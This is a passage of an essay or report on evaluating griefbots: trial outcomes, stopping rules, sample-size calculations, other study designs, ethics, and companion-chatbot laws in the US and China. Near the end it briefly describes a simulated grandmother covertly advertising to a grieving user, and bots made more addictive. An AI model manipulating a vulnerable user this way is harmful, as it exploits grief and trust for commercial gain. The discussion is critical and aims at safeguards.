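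### Outcomes, the ending and rules for stopping

The main outcome would be the PG-13-R score at 12 months. By then, even someone who joined a month after the death would have been bereaved for 13 months, so a DSM-5-TR diagnosis would be possible for every participant. Shorter assessments at one, three and six months would give some information about people who later drop out.

The trial would also measure daily functioning, contact with friends and family, dependence, and memory. To measure memory, it would use recordings made before anyone opens the app. Li and Lan suggest some warning signs of dependence: difficulty disengaging, persistent avoidance of the reality of the loss, and emotional reliance on the system. They also suspect that the effects vary with who died and with what the user wants, such as relief from guilt or the creation of new memories, so the researchers should record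 both at the start.

*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the chatbot app Character.AI, found that some feared a bot's personality would overwrite their real memories of the dead. Another user thought talking to such a bot was "not really very different" from talking at a grave. The trial could show whether either view is right.

Everyone would use the same version of the model throughout. Recruitment might take two years, during which a commercial model could change several times, and a change could itself upset people, as Replika's update did. The researchers could avoid this by running a model whose weights they had downloaded, but it would be at least three years old by the time they published. If the chatbots started producing dangerous replies, the researchers would have to intervene, but they should make the same change to both on the same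 day.

The trial also needs a planned ending. Lindemann expects a sudden stop to be extremely distressing, because users may feel thrown back to an earlier stage of grief. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) deals with how to design psychologically safe endings to relationships with AI. In this trial, participants could know the end date from the first day, have fewer chats in the last month, hold an optional farewell conversation, and then talk to a counsellor. The main assessment should come before the chats are reduced, or it would mix the effect of having a griefbot with the effect of losing it. Another assessment three months later would show whether losing it set people back. Some participants will want to keep the bot, so the researchers must decide whether to allow this before they recruit anyone.

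In GriefDiff, participants who cause concern or ask for more help can move to a more intensive programme, and the lead researcher can pause or stop the trial in consultation with the ethics committee. Neto and colleagues don't plan to have an independent monitoring committee or to analyse effects before the trial ends, because they don't expect information, self-help or groups to cause serious harm. Researchers don't have grounds to be that confident about griefbots, so a griefbot trial should have an independent committee that sees each group's results as they come in.

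A clinician should phone any participant who reports suicidal thoughts or whose PG-13-R score rises by more than measurement error, and should be able to pause that person's griefbot. The committee also needs a rule for the whole trial, such as halting recruitment if deterioration differs between groups by a set amount. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 14% even if the griefbot has no effect. The committee could reduce false alarms by using a stricter level for each check, but a very strict one would leave people exposed to a harmful bot for longer. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence to stop the trial for harm than to announce a benefit.

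### How many people the trial would need

The number depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of a false positive, counting differences in either direction, and aim for 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. On the bell curve, these two choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two average scores, the number of people needed in each group is

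n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, this gives about 175. If PG-13-R scores have a standard deviation of about 7, the trial could detect a difference of roughly two points.

For a difference between two rates of PGD, *p* and *q*, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 683 people per group. If researchers expect a quarter of participants to drop out, they need to recruit about 911 per group (683 ÷ 0.75).

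| Difference to detect | Per group at the end | Per group at the start | All three groups at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations in grief scores | 175 | 233 | about 700 |
| PGD rises from 10% to 15% | 683 | 911 | about 2,730 |
| PGD rises from 5% to 7.5% | about 1,470 | about 1,960 | about 5,880 |
| PGD rises from 30% to 45% | 160 | 213 | about 640 |

A trial large enough to show a benefit can therefore miss a serious harm. With 175 people per group at the end, a rise in PGD from 10% to 15% would mean about 26 cases instead of 17. The chance that this difference would be statistically significant is only about 29%. A typical result would be compatible with anything between a fall in PGD of two percentage points and a rise of twelve, and a company could truthfully announce that its griefbot caused "no significant increase" in PGD.

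The same trial could also count as a success even if the griefbot harmed some users. Suppose nine out of ten users end the year 3.2 points better off than they would have been without the griefbot, and one in ten ends it 8 points worse off. The average benefit is 2.1 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, which is the effect the trial was designed to detect.

In each of the last three rows of the table, PGD becomes 50% more common, but the number of participants needed varies enormously. Detecting harm takes far fewer participants when they already have a high risk of PGD. Unfortunately, a harmful griefbot would also hurt these people most.

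Adjusting for starting scores can reduce the number of people a trial needs to detect a difference in average grief. Neto and colleagues assume that starting scores correlate at 0.6 with later ones, in which case adjustment would reduce the 175 people needed per group to about 112. GriefDiff reduces the number to 85 by also averaging two later assessments. The reduction is usually much smaller for a yes-or-no diagnosis, so a trial that recruited fewer people because of these adjustments would be even worse at detecting harm.

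Sorting people by attachment anxiety makes the groups comparable, but the study would still have too few people to test Neimeyer's warning. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the griefbot's effect between anxious and secure users would take about 700 people per group remaining at the end of the study, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

One team may not be able to recruit 2,730 mourners who want a griefbot, but four teams could recruit about 700 each and combine their data if they agreed in advance to use the same bots, questionnaires and assessment dates.

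### Randomising an offer

Researchers can't stop people from using ChatGPT to imitate a dead parent, so a randomised encouragement study leaves everyone free to use a griefbot. It makes using one easier for a random half of the participants by giving them a free subscription and help with setting it up.

Suppose 60% of the encouraged group and 20% of the others use a griefbot, and grief scores end up 0.8 points lower on average in the encouraged group. The encouragement changed the behaviour of only 40% of people, so the estimated effect on them is a reduction of 0.8 / 0.4, or two points.

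This calculation assumes that the offer affects grief only through the griefbot. That would be false if a sympathetic researcher spent an hour going through Colin's messages with Maureen to set up the griefbot. It also assumes that the offer doesn't put anyone off using one. The result applies only to people whose use depends on the offer, so it excludes a man who would simulate his wife either way. The design also needs many more people. With a 40-point difference in use, detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on users takes about 1,090 people per group, before allowing for dropout.

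### Following people from their first chat

Researchers could also enrol thousands of people on the day they first open a griefbot and match each with a mourner who doesn't use one. They would match people on severity of grief, time since the death, who died and how, attachment style and existing social contact. This is probably the most practical way to look for uncommon harms, since no one has to agree to random assignment.

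The researchers must include people who, like Rebecca Nolan, left after one conversation. The design also assumes that the matching has captured every important difference between the two groups, which is doubtful because of confounding by severity. Researchers can at least calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to mislead them. Suppose PGD is 1.5 times as common among users after matching. A hidden trait could explain the whole increase if it was 2.4 times as common among users and made PGD 2.4 times as likely. A poorly measured difference in the severity of grief could easily be that large. If PGD were five times as common among users, a hidden trait would be a much less likely explanation, because both figures would have to be nearly 10.

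A better comparison group would be mourners who also wanted a griefbot but couldn't get one, for instance because the service didn't yet support their language. Researchers could compare how grief was changing in both groups in the month before the users' first chat. If the users' grief was already getting worse by comparison, the matching has failed.

### Randomising features inside an app

A company with thousands of customers could randomly assign half of its new users to a griefbot that limits use to 20 minutes a day, speaks as someone who has died rather than someone still alive, or refuses to describe events missing from its source material. A large service could easily recruit 911 people per group, and a time limit would test whether heavy use causes harm or only accompanies severe grief.

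Because every participant has a griefbot, such a study can show how to make griefbots safer but not whether people would be better off without them. Its results also depend on the feature working as intended. Someone who reaches a usage limit may open another chatbot straight away, so the researchers would have to ask about other apps.

Researchers can also vary a bot's features from day to day for the same person. On random evenings, Maureen's bot might end the chat by suggesting that she ring her sister, and the researchers could count the calls. This method works well for effects that appear within hours but badly for beliefs and memories, because what the bot tells her on Monday still affects them on Tuesday.

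Companies already know how to run such experiments but usually judge them by how long customers stay. Researchers studying griefbots would have to decide in advance to measure grief and functioning as the outcomes, and keep following people after they close their accounts.

### Studying what happens when people stop

Studying people as they stop using a griefbot could also show the effects of long use. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a version of their patient Eric who builds a griefbot of his mother by himself, comes to use it for several hours a day and asks a therapist to help him separate from it. Researchers could recruit people like him and randomly assign them to get that help immediately or after eight weeks.

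If grief rose in the first week and then fell below the level in the waiting group, the griefbot had probably been prolonging it. If grief rose and stayed high, the griefbot may have been helping, or losing it may have caused fresh grief. The study couldn't show what would have happened to Eric if he had never built the bot, because stopping isn't the same as never starting. The therapist's help might also account for some of the improvement. People who volunteer to stop have already decided that something is wrong, so contented users could respond differently.

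For contented users, a two-week pause might be acceptable if they could end it at any time. The number who ended the pause early would be a measure of how hard they find it to limit their use. Researchers could also compare gradual and abrupt endings among people who plan to leave anyway. The results would help companies that have to close a service.

### Is it right to randomise mourners?

Assigning people to groups by chance treats nobody unfairly as long as informed people can't tell which group will do better. Some people would still object that the trial gives a dangerous product to people in pain, and others that it withholds comfort from them. Hatherley and colleagues point out that anyone who is sure griefbots are too dangerous for therapy, or sure they will transform it, is making an untested empirical claim.

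Neto and colleagues decided against an untreated group in GriefDiff because their participants are vulnerable. That reason is weaker for a griefbot, which may not help, than for support that probably does. Still, a year is a long time to go without support, so the delayed-access group should get information about grief, regular check-ins and a referral if they get worse.

GriefDiff also never assigns high-risk people to its least intensive programme. A griefbot trial could apply the same principle by first offering anyone who already has PGD grief therapy, which has good evidence behind it. Those who decline therapy or face a long wait for it could then join the trial. Excluding everyone with PGD would spare them the trial's risks, but they could still buy a griefbot from a company the same day.

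Mary-Frances O'Connor's warning about the first shock of a loss is a good reason to begin with people bereaved for at least six months. The monitoring committee could admit more recent mourners after seeing the early results. If the researchers never admitted them, they would not learn how griefbots affect the people she is most worried about.

Other people have a stake in the simulation too. A commentary from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, mentions proposed guidelines that would restrict griefbots to adults and require both rules for retiring them and consent from mourners, heirs and the people whose data the bots use. Colin died suddenly and never gave an opinion on griefbots. A trial that required his written permission would exclude Maureen and nearly everyone else bereaved without warning. An ethics committee might instead accept the agreement of his closest relatives, provided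 there was no sign that he would have objected. His daughter could still be upset that the bot exists, so researchers should ask relatives how it affects them.

Researchers also have to decide how honest the simulation should be. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a therapist who might leave out an abusive parent's hostile language to help the patient forgive. This may be kind, but it makes the simulation less accurate. If each participant's griefbot followed a different policy, the trial would be testing several products at once. The researchers therefore need one rule for everybody and a way to exclude people for whom that rule would be cruel.

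### Who should have to prove what

Lindemann suggests classifying griefbots as medical devices for treating prolonged grief disorder (PGD). Under her proposal, several phases of testing would have to show that they benefit people with PGD and don't harm any users. They would then be available only to people with the diagnosis, not to the newly bereaved, and only under psychological or psychiatric supervision.

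She also wants to limit how companies use a mourner's trust. In her example, Stella talks every night to a simulation of her grandmother, which sends her a link to a T-shirt and tells her she would look gorgeous in it. If griefbots were medical devices, Stella's conversations would be patient data, and the company couldn't use them for hidden advertising. Regulators could also forbid companies from changing the dead person's character to make the bot more addictive.

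A trial can rule out harm above a certain size, but it can't prove that a product harms nobody. Suppose 10% of people develop PGD whether or not they use a griefbot. Researchers would need about 565 people per group at the end of the trial to rule out a rise of more than five percentage points, and about 3,530 per group to rule out a rise of more than two. A regulator would have to decide how much possible harm to accept, as it does with medicines.

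The classification would also miss many griefbots. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish services that openly sell simulations of the dead, such as Project December, from general ones such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use for the same purpose. Treating a general chatbot as a medical device because some customers use it to imitate their fathers would be difficult to enforce and hard to justify. Where separate bodies regulate AI and medical devices, it could also let a company delay or escape action while the two argued over who was responsible. A strict rule that covered only services that openly sell simulations of the dead might move mourners to general chatbots, which have no safeguards designed for grief.

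Others object in principle to restricting griefbots. Hatherley and colleagues, who cite Podosky's *Grief-bots and affective paternalism* (2025) among other works, call it infantilising to assume that grief makes people unable to tell fiction from reality. According to the Hastings Center commentary, griefbots are likely to become more accepted, as streamed funerals did during the pandemic, and if they do, people should be free to create them.

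Neither argument addresses dependence, because someone can know that a bot is fictional and still be unable to stop using it. Free choice also works better when people can find out what they are choosing, and Maureen currently can't look up how many customers got worse.

*A pessimistic approach to griefbots* (2025) uses a theory of the brain as a prediction system to defend something like Freud's view of grief, and reaches a gloomy conclusion about the bots. An argument like this can justify testing for a harm, but it is a poor basis for a ban because it can't show how large the harm is.

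Leaving companies to gather evidence voluntarily probably wouldn't work either. *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Interventions for Grief in China and Switzerland* (Licht-Handler, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a search of apps for depression and anxiety that claimed to use an evidence-based framework. Only 6.2% had published evidence that they worked. In studies in the United States and Britain, users of Help Texts, a texting service for mourners formerly called Grief Coach, found it helpful and mostly stayed with it, but neither study measured whether it was effective.

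The burden of proof should depend on what a company claims. If it advertises that its griefbot helps people heal, it should first have to show this in a trial with a comparison group. If it sells only conversation, adults should be free to buy it, but the company should have to measure what happens to them and publish the results, because it has the customer list and usage logs, which no mourner or outside researcher can get without its help.

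### What the law makes companies measure

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. Most griefbots seem to fit that definition. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they issued and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. They must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".

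The law doesn't require companies to measure grief, dependence or daily functioning. Even the number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because the report may contain only the items listed in the law, which don't include the number of users. If a griefbot company reports 500 referrals, they could come from 2,000 customers or 200,000. Referrals will also rise if a company gets better at recognising suicidal users, even if it has no more of them than before.

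This kind of detection is particularly difficult with griefbots. If Maureen types "I just want to be with you" to the simulated Colin, she may be thinking of suicide or only missing him. Software that ignores such messages could miss an emergency, but responding to all of them would send crisis numbers to many customers who don't need them. Detection also requires monitoring private conversations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that this may conflict with companies' privacy obligations.

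Other American states have similar priorities. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all 12 laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Three of the laws are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Oregon's has the strongest clinical standards. It requires companies to use clinical best practices when deciding how the AI should respond to someone who remains suicidal after a referral. Tobey and colleagues name Hawaii's as the only other law that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, but California's has a very similar requirement to use evidence-based methods.

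Several of these laws address emotional dependence, but only in minors, and newer laws for children go further. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that from January 2027, companion chatbots in New York may not suggest to anyone under 18 that they are real people with emotions or have an actual relationship with the child. A simulated mother who tells her bereaved son that she loves him could break that rule. In September 2026, California's governor signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. These protections don't apply to Maureen, who is 63.

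China's rules come closer to addressing the concerns about griefbots. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that simulate a human personality and way of communicating for ongoing emotional interaction. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they require safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users. The authorities identified emotional dependency as a risk of these services. A safety assessment could include a grief questionnaire, but a measure against addiction, such as a reminder to take a break, doesn't show whether users' grief is easing.

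A modest but more useful duty would be for a griefbot company to invite a random sample of 1,000 new customers each year to complete the PG-13-R and a few questions about functioning and social contact before their first chat. The company would survey them again after three and twelve months, including those who had closed their accounts. It would publish how many replied, how many got reliably worse and how each symptom changed. It would also let independent researchers compare these customers with similar mourners who had never used a griefbot.
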